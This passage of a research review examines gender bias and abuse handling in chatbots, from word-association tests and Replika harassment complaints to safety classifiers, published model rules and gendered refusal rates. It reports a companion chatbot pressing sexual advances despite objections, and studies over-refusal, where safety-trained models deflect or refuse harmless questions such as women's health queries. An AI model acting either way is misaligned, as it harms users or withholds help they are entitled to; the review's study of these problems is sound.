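| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human readers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

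Only 2.2% of the models' stories had a female animal, and more than half of those animals were cats. Two of the models also appear in the studies of human workers. GPT-4o mostly wrote about women in the test by Chen and colleagues, and Gadhia and colleagues followed the Olmo 3 model family through training. Whatever these models learned about human workers from tuning did not carry over to their stories about animals.

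The contrast comes partly from how the tests were designed. Chen and colleagues asked for the character's full name, which nearly forces a choice of gender, while an animal in a three-sentence story can remain "it" or "the bear". But when the models did give the animal a gender, they chose male 95% of the time, a ratio of about 19 to 1. In 300 popular children's books, male animals outnumber female ones by only two to one, according to Nield (2026) in *'Virtually Absent'*.

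Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models to stay neutral as a safeguard against bias, and that this neutrality removes female characters while leaving many male ones. The results for Olmo 3 fit the first part of this explanation. The model rarely gave an animal a gender, but when it did, it made about the same share female as the human readers did. GPT-5.1 gave animals a gender more often than people did and made nearly all of them male, so neutrality can't be the main reason it wrote so few females.

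It is also unclear whether the neutrality comes from tuning. English speakers often call an animal "it", and 64% of the human stories about birds gave the bird no gender either. Finkley and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell whether the neutrality is a trained safeguard or ordinary English usage. Running the same prompts on the base version of Olmo 3 would be an easy first check.

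### Neutral answers and biased associations

Guey and colleagues found that models answer direct questions neutrally but produce stereotyped writing. This contrast resembles the one psychologists draw between explicit bias, which people express when asked for their opinion, and implicit bias, which shows in their automatic associations. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; later published in *PNAS*) applied this distinction to chatbots. GPT-4 did very well on the explicit tests. For example, when the facts given could not settle a question, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

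The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other tuned models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or labels next to each word. With science and humanities subjects and the labels "girl" and "boy", the bias score is

bias = (humanities words given to "girl" / all words given to "girl") + (science words given to "boy" / all words given to "boy") − 1

A score of 1 means a complete split along stereotyped lines, and 0 means no bias. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl" and the reverse to "boy", which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. All eight models linked boys with science. Larger models tended to have stronger biases across the study's 21 stereotypes, which also covered race, religion and health.

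Bai and colleagues tested whether such associations affect decisions by having the models write short profiles of two people and then divide tasks between them. In one example, a married couple, Julia and Ben, were to lead workshops on weddings and management. The models tended to assign career workshops, leadership roles and science to men. The bias was weaker than in the word test. The models declined only about 20% of the decision prompts.

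All eight models had already been through post-training, so these results don't show that tuning left associations from pretraining unchanged. The word test may also exaggerate a weak association, because the models had to choose a label for every word. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have long disagreed about what the test behind this method measures, even when people take it.

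A model may produce a biased association even though it can identify the bias afterward. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT made biased word associations, then immediately pointed out the bias after a follow-up prompt. In post-training, models learn to oppose stereotypes, but this training may affect their replies mainly when the conversation makes bias an obvious topic.

### Judgments about harm to women and men

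Some biases in tuned models favor women, which would be surprising if the models simply reproduced old stereotypes. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT-4 whether it was acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average response was 1 for the woman and 4.2 for the man. For torture, a more extreme act, the averages were 4.25 for the woman and 4.74 for the man, which is not a clear difference.

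Fulgu and Capraro attribute the gap to post-training. They argue that if GPT-4 had learned from its training text to protect women in general, it should also have objected more to torturing a woman. Human trainers may have paid more attention to abuse because it is more central to debates about gender equality. When GPT-4 ranked all the acts in a single list, it did not distinguish between female and male victims. The contrast with its answers in separate conversations resembles the split between explicit and implicit bias, but equal treatment is also much easier when "abuse a woman" and "abuse a man" appear in the same list.

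The same study found that GPT models assigned masculine phrases to girls far more often than feminine phrases to boys. GPT-3.5 described the child as a girl every time, whether the child wanted to be a firefighter or a nurse. When a child wrote about drawing himself as a boy, the model chose a girl in nine of ten attempts and mentioned diversity as a reason in five of them. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its choice, and Fulgu and Capraro tested no base model.

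Results vary among newer models. Bolzoni and Capraro repeated both tests on ten models and found that GPT-5.5 no longer treated masculine and feminine phrases differently. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 clearly attributed masculine phrases to girls more often than feminine phrases to boys, and Claude's result depended on including phrases that stated the child's gender. Three models showed the opposite pattern. Turning a model into an assistant therefore does not always produce this kind of overcorrection.

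The moral judgments have been more persistent. Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman, and across all ten the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. GPT-5.5, however, had large gaps for both, at 5.06 and 4.22 points respectively. That weakens the argument that the bias must come from training focused on violence against women. Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that models may be amplifying a human tendency in their training text, since people in earlier experiments were also more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman.

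*Harsher on Male?* examines the role of tuning more directly. Models responded to accounts of conflicts between partners in which the narrator admits to bad behavior and asks for advice. Ten finished models put the full blame on male narrators an average of 23 percentage points more often than on female ones. The paper also compares base and tuned versions of a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba. Men received more punitive language, and tuning often widened that gap, while the more therapeutic language toward women remained. The base model's replies already differed by gender, so in this case post-training seems to have strengthened a bias that began in pretraining.

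## How chatbots answer sexual and abusive messages

In the late 2010s, Apple's voice assistant Siri sometimes answered the insult "You're a bitch" with "I'd blush if I could." UNESCO used that reply as the title of a 2019 report, arguing that when an assistant with a woman's voice responds to insults with flirtation or thanks, it reinforces the idea that women are subservient and tolerate abuse. As with the imaginary secretary Emma, the stereotype is in the female persona's coy manner.

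A stereotype like this can come from a chatbot's design rather than its training data. In techUK's *Inclusive Conversational AI*, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser write that flirtatious replies from voice assistants were often a design choice. By April 2019, Siri's reply to the same insult had changed to "I don't know how to respond to that." A company can make such a change by editing a script, without retraining a model.

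It is harder to establish whether these replies harm women. Cercas Curry and Rieser mention reports of children learning bad manners from voice assistants, but say the effect on society remains to be seen. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) object to abusing a machine because it imitates the harassment of women, and because submissive replies from female personas reinforce sexist stereotypes. They don't argue that the abuse is wrong in itself.

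### How often users send such messages

Some estimates of how often users send sexual or abusive messages come from a chatbot that a university team built for a competition. In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) searched 360,000 of the chatbot's conversations with American customers for keywords and estimated that 4% included sexually explicit messages. Their 2019 paper, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, found abuse in about 5% of 600,000 conversations, most of it sexually explicit.

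The developer of another chatbot, Mitsuku, reported that up to 30% of its conversations were abusive or sexual. Cercas Curry and Rieser suggest several reasons for the gap: the estimates may define abuse differently, Mitsuku appeared on screen as a young blonde woman, and its users typed instead of speaking.

Keyword searches can flag harmless swearing and miss subtler abuse, so for ConvAbuse, eight gender studies students labeled 6,837 messages to three chatbots. At least three students rated each message. They marked a message as abusive in about 20% of the ratings, and 92% of the abuse targeted the chatbot itself. Sexual harassment made up 39.65% of the abuse labels, sexism 19.44% and attacks on intelligence 12.41%. The categories overlap, and nearly half of the sexist messages were also labeled as sexual harassment.

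This mix differs from that of social media. In one collection of Twitter posts used for comparison, fewer than half of the abusive posts addressed the reader directly. Training data drawn mainly from such text would contain plenty of abuse but fewer examples of the kind chatbots receive, and probably fewer replies from the person under attack.

The three chatbots in ConvAbuse received different amounts of abuse:

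| Chatbot | Purpose | Signs of gender | Users' messages | Years of data | Ratings that found abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | Social conversation | Female name and voice | Spoken | 2017–2018 | 27.2% |
| ELIZA | Imitating a psychotherapist | Female-sounding name | Typed | 2002–2007 | 21.2% |
| CarbonBot | Selling carbon offsets for flights | None | Typed | 2019–2020 | 6.7% |

Alana also received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than the others. This may not be because it seemed female, since the chatbots also differ in almost everything else in the table. CarbonBot told users that it would record their conversations for research, and a person who wants to offset a flight has less reason to discuss sex than someone chatting for fun. Cercas Curry and colleagues do note that earlier research also suggests users abuse chatbots more when they seem female.

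The researchers' choice of messages also widened the gap. For Alana and ELIZA, they deliberately included many conversations with words from lists of profanity and hate speech, but they labeled every message to CarbonBot, so the percentages don't show how common abuse was on each system. To isolate the effect of gender, researchers would need to randomly assign users to the same chatbot under different names and voices.

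Random assignment matters because different chatbots attract different users. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, all from 2023, in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* An automatic filter flagged harassment in 0.20% to 7.03% of users' first messages, depending on the model, before the model had written anything. After a reply, the range was 0.34% to 2.26%. The filter also flags requests for toxic text, so not all of the flagged messages targeted the model. Still, much of the difference between models must come from who used them and what those users wanted.

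After correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.90% of all user messages mistreated the model, a category that includes attempts to override its rules. Sexual coercion, meaning pressure on the model for sexual content, made up 0.32% of messages. These figures count messages, so they aren't comparable with the earlier shares of conversations. Most of the messages came from a website where people test and compare models, which attracts more rule-breaking than ordinary use. The detectors also missed some abuse, which would lower the estimates.

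### Which replies people consider appropriate

The two studies by Cercas Curry and Rieser are the most direct evidence on how chatbots of the 2010s responded to sexual and abusive messages. The researchers turned real users' messages into short prompts of four types: questions about gender and sexuality ("Are you gay?"), sexual comments ("I love watching porn"), sexualized insults, and sexual demands ("Will you have sex with me?"). They collected 689 replies to 35 prompts from a range of chatbots in the 2018 study, and 2,441 replies to 109 prompts in the 2019 study.

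Two annotators sorted the replies into 14 types. The researchers left out ungrammatical and incoherent replies and asked 472 online workers to rate whether each of the others would be acceptable in a workplace. The researchers then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of reply | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." | 0.480 |
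| No answer | Silence | 0.445 |
| Joke | "Dirt, grime" (after "Talk dirty to me") | 0.429 |
| Not knowing | "I don't understand." | 0.429 |
| Chastising | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." | 0.423 |
| Deflection | "We were discussing you, not me." | 0.414 |
| Playing along | "That's right, I am a woman bot." | 0.408 |
| Humorous refusal | "You got the wrong type of assistant." | 0.406 |
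| Avoiding a direct answer | "I'm still figuring that out." | 0.401 |
| Search results | A list of web pages | 0.391 |
| Flirtation | "In the cloud, no one knows what you're wearing." | 0.344 |
| Retaliation | An insult in return | 0.341 |

People rated polite refusals highest, and flirtation and retaliation well below the other types of reply. The highest-rated and lowest-rated types differed by 0.139, while scores within a single type typically had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.22. Many people must therefore have rated some flirtatious replies above some polite refusals.

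Flirtation's low average score is probably due in part to how Cercas Curry and Rieser excluded careless workers. They removed anyone who gave high ratings to replies from adult chatbots more than 55% of the time. Those chatbots mostly flirted, so the rule also removed people who sincerely found flirting acceptable. The size of the effect is unknown. It matters less for the finding that polite refusal scored higher than silence, jokes and deflection.

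The highest-rated reply also depended on the message and the rater. After sexual demands, avoiding a direct answer scored slightly higher than polite refusal (0.483 versus 0.465). Chastising scored 0.453 after insults but 0.404 after questions about gender and sexuality. People aged 45 and over gave jokes an average of 0.308, while every younger group gave them more than 0.42. Differences between male and female raters were small and not statistically significant.

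These scores measure what onlookers consider appropriate, not which replies stop the abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser say that only tests with real users could show that. Zeng and colleagues offer a little evidence on apologies. Within a conversation, users were more likely to turn hostile after the model apologized. But apologies often follow mistakes, which annoy users anyway, and models that apologized more received less hostility overall.

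A reply that people find more appropriate than flirting can still fit a stereotype. Sheryl Brahnam, a researcher cited in the 2018 study, argues that several common responses fit stereotypes when the chatbot has a female persona. A chatbot that complies plays the victim, one that retaliates plays the "bitch", and one that doesn't recognize the abuse plays the innocent. By that standard, the commercial assistants' frequent claims not to understand also fit a stereotype.

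### Scripted and data-trained chatbots

Alley was a hand-written chatbot for people learning English, with a cat as its persona. It received the highest average score of any system, 0.452, and politely refused 31% of the time. According to Cercas Curry and Rieser, it was the only chatbot with an explicit policy on abuse, which it detected with a simple list of bad words.

The four commercial assistants scored between 0.418 and 0.431. They mostly played along, joked or said they didn't know how to answer. Microsoft's Cortana politely refused in 17% of its replies, but Amazon's Alexa did so in only 2%. Siri was more confrontational than the others, and in the 2018 study it usually chastised users for sexualized insults.

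Chatbots that had learned from conversations generally did worse. Many of their replies made no sense, and only two of the four, Cleverbot and NeuralConvo, ever refused politely. One of the other two, which picked its replies from a collection of existing messages, insulted the user back 38% of the time. Its average score was 0.355, close to that of Captain Howdy, an adult chatbot whose replies were mostly insults.

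The adult chatbots show that scripts can contain gender stereotypes too. Cercas Curry and Rieser found that most of these chatbots' insults came from male personas and often included homophobic abuse, apparently on the assumption that the user was a man. Their creators presumably chose that behavior to suit the characters. Both scripted and data-trained chatbots flirted and retaliated, so we can't tell from a flirtatious reply alone whether a writer or the training text is responsible.

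### The model trained on cleaned text

Cercas Curry and Rieser also tested whether offensive training text causes inappropriate replies. Henderson and colleagues had argued that dialogue models can absorb the biases in human conversations. If that were the main problem, a model trained on text without abuse should respond better. The researchers therefore trained a simple dialogue model on 20,000 message-reply pairs from Reddit that had been filtered semi-automatically with a hand-made dictionary of swear words.

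Even with the cleaned text, 44% of the model's replies in the 2019 study came across as flirtatious, and its average score of 0.379 matched those of two adult chatbots. The researchers had seen similar results in 2018 and attributed them to how people construct meaning from context, rather than to biased data.

The experiment is good evidence that a model does not need to learn from obscene text to produce replies that people read as flirting. It does not rule out the training data as a cause of these replies.

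Cleaning training data removes offensive words but doesn't add examples of how to respond to them. Suppose 100 of the original Reddit pairs contained a sexual remark, and the other person objected in 40 of them. A filter that removed every pair with a sexual word would delete all 100, including the 40 objections. The model would then have no examples of anyone objecting to such a remark. Its closest examples would be friendly replies to harmless messages, so it would learn to imitate those.

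The replies fit this explanation. When the prompt was "I love watching porn", the model answered "Please tell me more about that!" This sounds flirtatious only because the reader understands the prompt, and the same answer would be ordinary politeness after "I love watching football." If the filter had removed the word "porn" from the training text, the model could hardly have told the two prompts apart.

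ELIZA's programmers had it ask users to "tell me more" about whatever they had mentioned, and the annotators classed most of its replies as deflection. A deflecting question can be hard to tell from a flirtatious one. The two annotators' agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both were Western women of roughly similar age. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledged that this might have introduced bias and planned to involve a wider group.

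This supports their point that the meaning depends on context. However, it also means that the 44% partly measures how often a bland reply sounds suggestive after a sexual prompt, so it is not the rate at which the model had learned to flirt.

The experiment also didn't include the same model trained on unfiltered text. Without that comparison, the cleaned model's 44% rate of flirtatious replies doesn't show how much cleaning helped, if at all. The other data-trained chatbots can't serve as the comparison because their designs and training text were different.

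The training set is also small, at only 20,000 pairs. The fantasy-game chatbot that Dinan and colleagues trained had first learned from more than 100,000 times as many Reddit examples. A model trained on so few pairs probably relies heavily on stock phrases that suit almost any message. Its results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves after learning from a large part of the web, where people do sometimes refuse sexual advances.

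A better test would train the same model separately on four versions of the data: the original text, the cleaned text, the cleaned text with added examples of people declining sexual remarks, and the cleaned text with the same number of unrelated examples. If only the examples of declining reduced the flirtatious replies, the likely cause would be the lack of such examples in the training data. Annotators could also read each reply paired with a harmless prompt and count how many still seemed flirtatious.

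### Lee Luda and Replika

Private conversations are far more intimate than filtered Reddit text. Lee Luda, a chatbot available in South Korea between 2020 and 2021, was trained on private messages, and its developer gave it the persona of a young woman. People tease and flatter their partners in private messages, so a model trained on them might answer a stranger's sexual remark just as affectionately. The persona could also have contributed by inviting more sexual remarks and making the same reply seem more feminine.

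The Lee Luda case can't show whether the chatbot's persona or its training text mattered more, because users encountered both at once. Separating them would require testing the same model with a different persona, and the same persona on a model trained on different text.

Some users of the companion app Replika complained that the chatbot made sexual advances toward them. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023 and narrowed them to 35,105 negative ones. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800, or 2.3% of the negative reviews. The model may have missed others.

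In 22.1% of the 800 complaints, users said the chatbot persisted despite their objections. Another 13.2% mentioned unwanted sexual photos or requests for photos, and 11.6% described sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription. Some users had tried to prevent this with the app's settings. One had made the chatbot a "brother" so that it wouldn't flirt, but reported that it flirted anyway.

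Training data is a plausible cause of Replika's sexual replies. By August 2021, the app ran on its developer's own version of GPT-2, which was trained further using user feedback. If users who enjoyed sexual conversations gave more positive feedback, this training could have made sexual replies more common for everyone. Namvarpour and colleagues couldn't test this because they had only the reviews and public information about the app.

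The timeline of complaints suggests that product decisions also mattered. In September 2022, Replika's avatars began sending selfies, and complaints rose sharply. They apparently peaked that December, at 2.97% of the month's reviews, just before the media began covering the problem. After Italy's data protection authority intervened in early 2023, the company restricted sexual features, and complaints fell considerably. Several things changed at once, but the features explain a fall soon after the restrictions better than the model's original training text does.

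The reviews are weaker evidence about gender stereotypes, because users complained about both male and female avatars and the study doesn't compare the two. The clearest difference between them came from the company, which let only female avatars send erotic selfies until it extended the feature to male ones in December 2022. The original restriction presented female characters as sexual objects, regardless of what the model had learned from its training text.

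Other companion chatbots also tended to go along with sexual messages. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analyzed screenshots of conversations that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used GPT-4.1 to sort replies into a simplified version of Cercas Curry and Rieser's categories. The chatbots played along or flirted in roughly 60% to 70% of replies to strongly sexual messages and in about 45% of replies to harassment. Refusals and deflections each made up less than 10% of replies.

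Those percentages probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. People tend to post their most surprising or amusing conversations, and GPT-4.1's labels agreed with human ones only 61.3% of the time. Many users had also chosen an app for romance or role-play, and the category doesn't distinguish playing along with a scene that an adult user has requested from accepting an insult.

### How newer assistants respond to abuse

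Recent general-purpose assistants respond very differently to abuse. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in English and Chinese, using data from July 2026. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, such as help with code or writing. Over five messages, the user moved from frustration to insults and then to sustained personal abuse. The researchers ran 48 conversations per model and used three other language models to label the replies.

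By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had unconditionally ended the conversation in 24 of its 48 tests, typically with the line "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." It never commented on the abuse. GPT-5.6 Sol unconditionally ended the conversation in 15 tests. Four models never did, including both of Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 of its 48 final replies and always offered further help, but it continued the task in only 7, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

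A reply that objects to the user's tone and offers help is close to a polite refusal or a mild reprimand by the standard of the older studies. Continuing to work without comment is harder to interpret. It could be a sensible way to ignore provocation, but from an assistant with a woman's name and voice it might look like the submissiveness that UNESCO criticized. Guey and colleagues gave the models no gendered persona, so their test can't show whether a female persona would change the replies.

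The test also didn't include sexual messages or check for flirtation, apology or humor, so it can't confirm that newer assistants have stopped flirting. Repeating the 2019 study on them would be the obvious next step, but Cercas Curry and Rieser could not publish all their prompts for legal reasons, so other researchers would have to write new ones.

The share of final replies that objected to the abuse ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the model. Pretraining data alone is unlikely to explain this range. Later training is a more likely cause, although a provider's hidden instructions could also have contributed.

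## Training chatbots to refuse

A company can stop a chatbot from flirting with abusive users without changing its language model, by adding a classifier that detects abuse and replaces the model's reply with a fixed one. It can also change the model itself by training it on examples of refusals or by rewarding answers that follow written rules. To compare these methods, suppose a user asks for help with a recipe and then writes, "What are you wearing, sweetheart?"

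### A classifier with a fixed reply

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju et al., 2020) tested the classifier method on a version of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot trained mainly on Reddit. The classifier checked both the user's message and the model's draft reply. If it flagged either, the software either changed the subject or apologized for not knowing what to say and added, "Thank you for sharing and talking to me though."

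The chatbot in the example could therefore thank the user for a sexual remark. If the chatbot had a woman's name and voice, this reply would resemble the submissive answers that UNESCO criticized. The developers wrote the reply themselves, so the training text would not be the cause.

The classifier also has to recognize the remark, which contains no swear words and would be harmless between friends choosing outfits. To collect subtle examples, Xu and colleagues paid people to provoke chatbots into offensive replies and gathered 5,784 conversations. A classifier trained on most of them scored 80.8 out of 100 at spotting offensive messages in the rest, while classifiers trained without them scored about 61. A version that was given only the latest message scored 78.3, so the new examples helped much more than the earlier messages did.

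The researchers then had people judge replies to 180 conversations of this kind. The original model's replies were acceptable 55% of the time. An ordinary safety classifier raised this to 87.2%, and the one trained on provocations raised it to 94.4%. The provocations ranged from hate speech to personal attacks, so these figures don't show how well the system handled sexual harassment in particular.

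### Examples of declining

When Cercas Curry and Rieser filtered their Reddit text, they removed offensive messages along with any good replies to them. Xu and colleagues recognized this weakness and tried keeping the messages but replacing the replies. In one example, a person writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The new reply suggests talking about Party City, a chain of party-supply stores.

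In the same way, a training example could keep the remark about clothes and replace a flirtatious answer with a change of subject. Ordinary next-word training then makes the model more likely to change the subject after similar remarks. The classifier is needed only to prepare the data.

This method sharply reduced offensive replies, but it also made the model change the subject far too often. The table shows how versions of the model replied to real Reddit conversations and to small talk from ConvAI2:

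| Training | Replies to Reddit flagged as offensive | Fixed replies to Reddit | Fixed replies to small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 10.0% | – | – |
| Safety examples with an apology, added late | 1.8% | 50.4% | 1.2% |
| Safety examples with a change of subject, added late | 0.9% | 66.1% | 0.2% |
| Safety examples with a change of subject, from the start | 0.1% | 97.2% | 0.4% |

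The classifier that Xu and colleagues used to filter their Reddit training data removed about 30% of the examples. A model that changes the subject in 66% or 97% of Reddit conversations is therefore probably deflecting many harmless messages. It may have learned to change the subject in response to any Reddit-style text, whether or not anyone has been offensive. The rates also depend on how much weight the researchers gave the safety examples.

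Facebook's parent company, Meta, later tried to correct such problems in BlenderBot 3. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes training the model to make known unsafe replies less likely, and also training it on a range of safe replies instead of just one. Penalizing a flirtatious answer to the remark about clothes makes that answer less likely but doesn't show the model what to write instead. The team also discouraged the model from using its fixed reply in safe conversations.

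The wording of the new reply may affect what the user does next. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Paranjape and colleagues that measured how often users of another chatbot repeated their offensive behavior. Users repeated it less often when the chatbot avoided the subject and used their name than when it asked why they had made the comment, confronted them or showed empathy. These results are more direct evidence about stopping abuse than onlookers' ratings are, but they come from one chatbot and may not apply to others.

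### Preference training with written rules

Developers can also write down how a chatbot should behave and use those rules to choose between possible answers. Suppose the model drafts three replies to the user in the kitchen:

- "Wouldn't you like to know?"
- "I can't discuss sexual content."
- "I'm an AI, so I don't wear anything. Shall we get back to the sauce?"

A person or another model compares the drafts with the rules. The first draft would rank last under a rule against flirting, and the third might rank above the second under a rule against needless refusals. Preference training then makes replies like the preferred draft more likely. The same process can teach a model when not to refuse. If someone asks what to wear to a mammogram, a refusal is the worse of the two answers.

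Anthropic publishes its rules for Claude in a long document. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behavior. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses the document to produce many kinds of artificial training data.

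Written rules can change the composition of the training data. A short passage about respectful behavior could lead to thousands of example conversations, and the model that writes them fills in details the rules leave open. If it usually writes about a man harassing a female assistant, the next model will be trained on few examples of a woman harassing a male assistant. Anyone studying gender in this data would need to examine the generated conversations as well as the rules.

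### What the rules allow

OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which pairs sample requests with good and bad answers. The February 2025 version prohibited only sexual content involving minors in all circumstances and allowed erotica in some contexts, according to Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) permitted erotica only where the context made it appropriate, such as science, history, news or art. Several of its examples treat a refusal as the mistake:

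| User's request | Answer that follows the rules | Answer that breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| A steamy story about sex on a train | A suggestive story without explicit details | An explicit story |
| What happens during vaginal intercourse | A factual explanation | A refusal to write erotica |
| A paragraph criticizing "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people | The paragraph | A refusal |
| A roast of the user, a short and balding professor | Jokes about his height and hair | A refusal |

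The same document bars slurs, insults and demeaning language about protected groups, which include women and men. A separate rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is easier to set aside, so a model may mock a professor's hairline if a user asks for a roast, but it still may not demean women or men as a group.

Mild stereotyped jokes are harder to classify. A joke about husbands who never ask for directions relies on a stereotype, but many people wouldn't call it demeaning. OpenAI's examples in the section on hateful content involve a gay student, Christians, a roommate ad that excludes white people, and conversion therapy. None is a joke about women or men, so people who apply the rules may disagree about such jokes.

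OpenAI's rules on hateful content and abuse cover what the model writes, so they don't settle how it should answer a user who insults it. Anthropic has addressed part of that problem by letting Claude end conversations. Emma Roth of The Verge reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could do this as a last resort, after a user had repeatedly asked for harmful content despite refusals and attempts to redirect. Anthropic said it wanted to protect the potential welfare of the model, which had shown "apparent distress" in such exchanges.

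This purpose is narrower than avoiding a submissive female persona. That might explain why neither Claude model ended a conversation in the 2026 test of repeated abuse, which began with ordinary requests.

OpenAI came close to allowing much more sexual content. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025, but the company delayed it twice and then shelved it (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). In March 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). In September, the project still had no launch date and the limits on erotic content remained (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

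OpenAI has tightened the rules for all users it identifies as under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes the version they receive, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. These rules restrict the chatbot's manner as well as explicit content, so they could prevent the coy replies that a ban on erotica would permit.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, though OpenAI had removed passages about kindness and loving humanity. He describes the document as what the company aspires to, so a chatbot's actual refusals still need testing.

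### Refusals that depend on the user's gender

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) reports the most detailed test of whether a chatbot refuses women and men at different rates. The test used GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Each conversation began with a short biography of an imaginary user, followed by a request such as "How do people cheat on tests?" The study also varied the user's age, ethnicity, politics and favorite football team, and used more than 225,000 requests in total.

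GPT-3.5 wrote five biographies for women and five for men. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users but not others, because the rest show no difference between users. GPT-4o then labeled each reply as an answer or a refusal. A polite change of subject counted as a refusal, even without a phrase like "I'm sorry."

GPT-3.5 refused women's requests for restricted information significantly more often than men's (p = 0.02). It also refused women's requests for right-leaning political arguments more often (p = 0.01), but the difference for left-leaning arguments was not significant.

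These gaps were small, at about 3 percentage points for restricted information and 4 to 5 points for right-leaning arguments, judging by the study's variance figures. Users' politics had a far larger effect. The model refused right-leaning requests from liberals 76% of the time, compared with 44% for conservatives.

Chance could explain the gap for restricted information. Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for Black users written from the same instructions, and did the same for White users. Refusals of restricted information differed significantly even between sets describing the same group. Refusals for five women and five men may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to gender, such as their hobbies or hometowns.

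The researchers found no such variation for political requests, which makes the political gap more convincing. GPT-3.5 seems to have treated women as more liberal than men and so refused them conservative arguments. Women lean more liberal than men in American surveys, but applying that average to one user is stereotyping by EIGE's definition.

The result is harder to interpret because the biographies were themselves stereotyped. The women's biographies mentioned gender explicitly, with phrases like "as a woman", while the men's did not, so some of the difference may come from mentioning gender at all. A better test would use biographies for women and men that differ only in a name or a single word.

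Li and colleagues studied only GPT-3.5, in June 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced it, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. The study also can't show which stage of training caused the gap. GPT-3.5 could have learned from its pretraining text to associate women with liberal politics, and preference training could then have rewarded answers that agree with the user. Testing an open model with the same biographies after each stage would help separate these causes.

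### Refusing harmless questions

Even an accurate classifier can mostly flag harmless messages if abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are abusive, close to the 0.9% that Zeng and colleagues estimated. A classifier that catches 90% of the abuse and wrongly flags 2% of everything else would produce

90 correct alarms + 198 false alarms = 288 refusals

About 69% of the refusals would then go to people who had done nothing wrong. These mistaken refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. Questions about breast exams or vaginal bleeding share words with sexual messages, so a chatbot that refused 2% of harmless messages overall could refuse a much higher share of questions about women's health.

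Early safety systems sometimes avoided whole topics on purpose. Xu and colleagues built a classifier to detect subjects their chatbot should avoid, including medical advice, sexual content and relationships. They trained it on messages from Reddit forums devoted to each topic, although they noted that some messages were off topic. A question about contraception could belong to all three categories. Their worry that a weak chatbot would give bad medical advice was reasonable in 2020, but the same policy would leave some women without basic information.

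OpenAI addresses this problem with a rule that a model should explain intercourse factually. The rule's example shows that the company considers such refusals a mistake, but not how often they still occur. To measure that, researchers could write matched questions about women's and men's health, such as pain during sex or screening for breast and prostate cancer, and ask a model each one many times. Comparing both sets with questions about knees or eyesight would show whether the model avoids sexual health in general or women's health more than men's.

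OpenAI's written rule protects both genders equally, but a model learns from examples, which may cover one gender more than the other. If the safety data contained 900 rejected jokes about women and 100 about men, the model might learn to refuse a joke about wives but tell the same joke about husbands. GPT-4 objects more strongly to abusing a woman than a man, which makes such a difference plausible. But moral judgments and jokes are different tasks, so refusals of jokes about women and men need to be compared directly.

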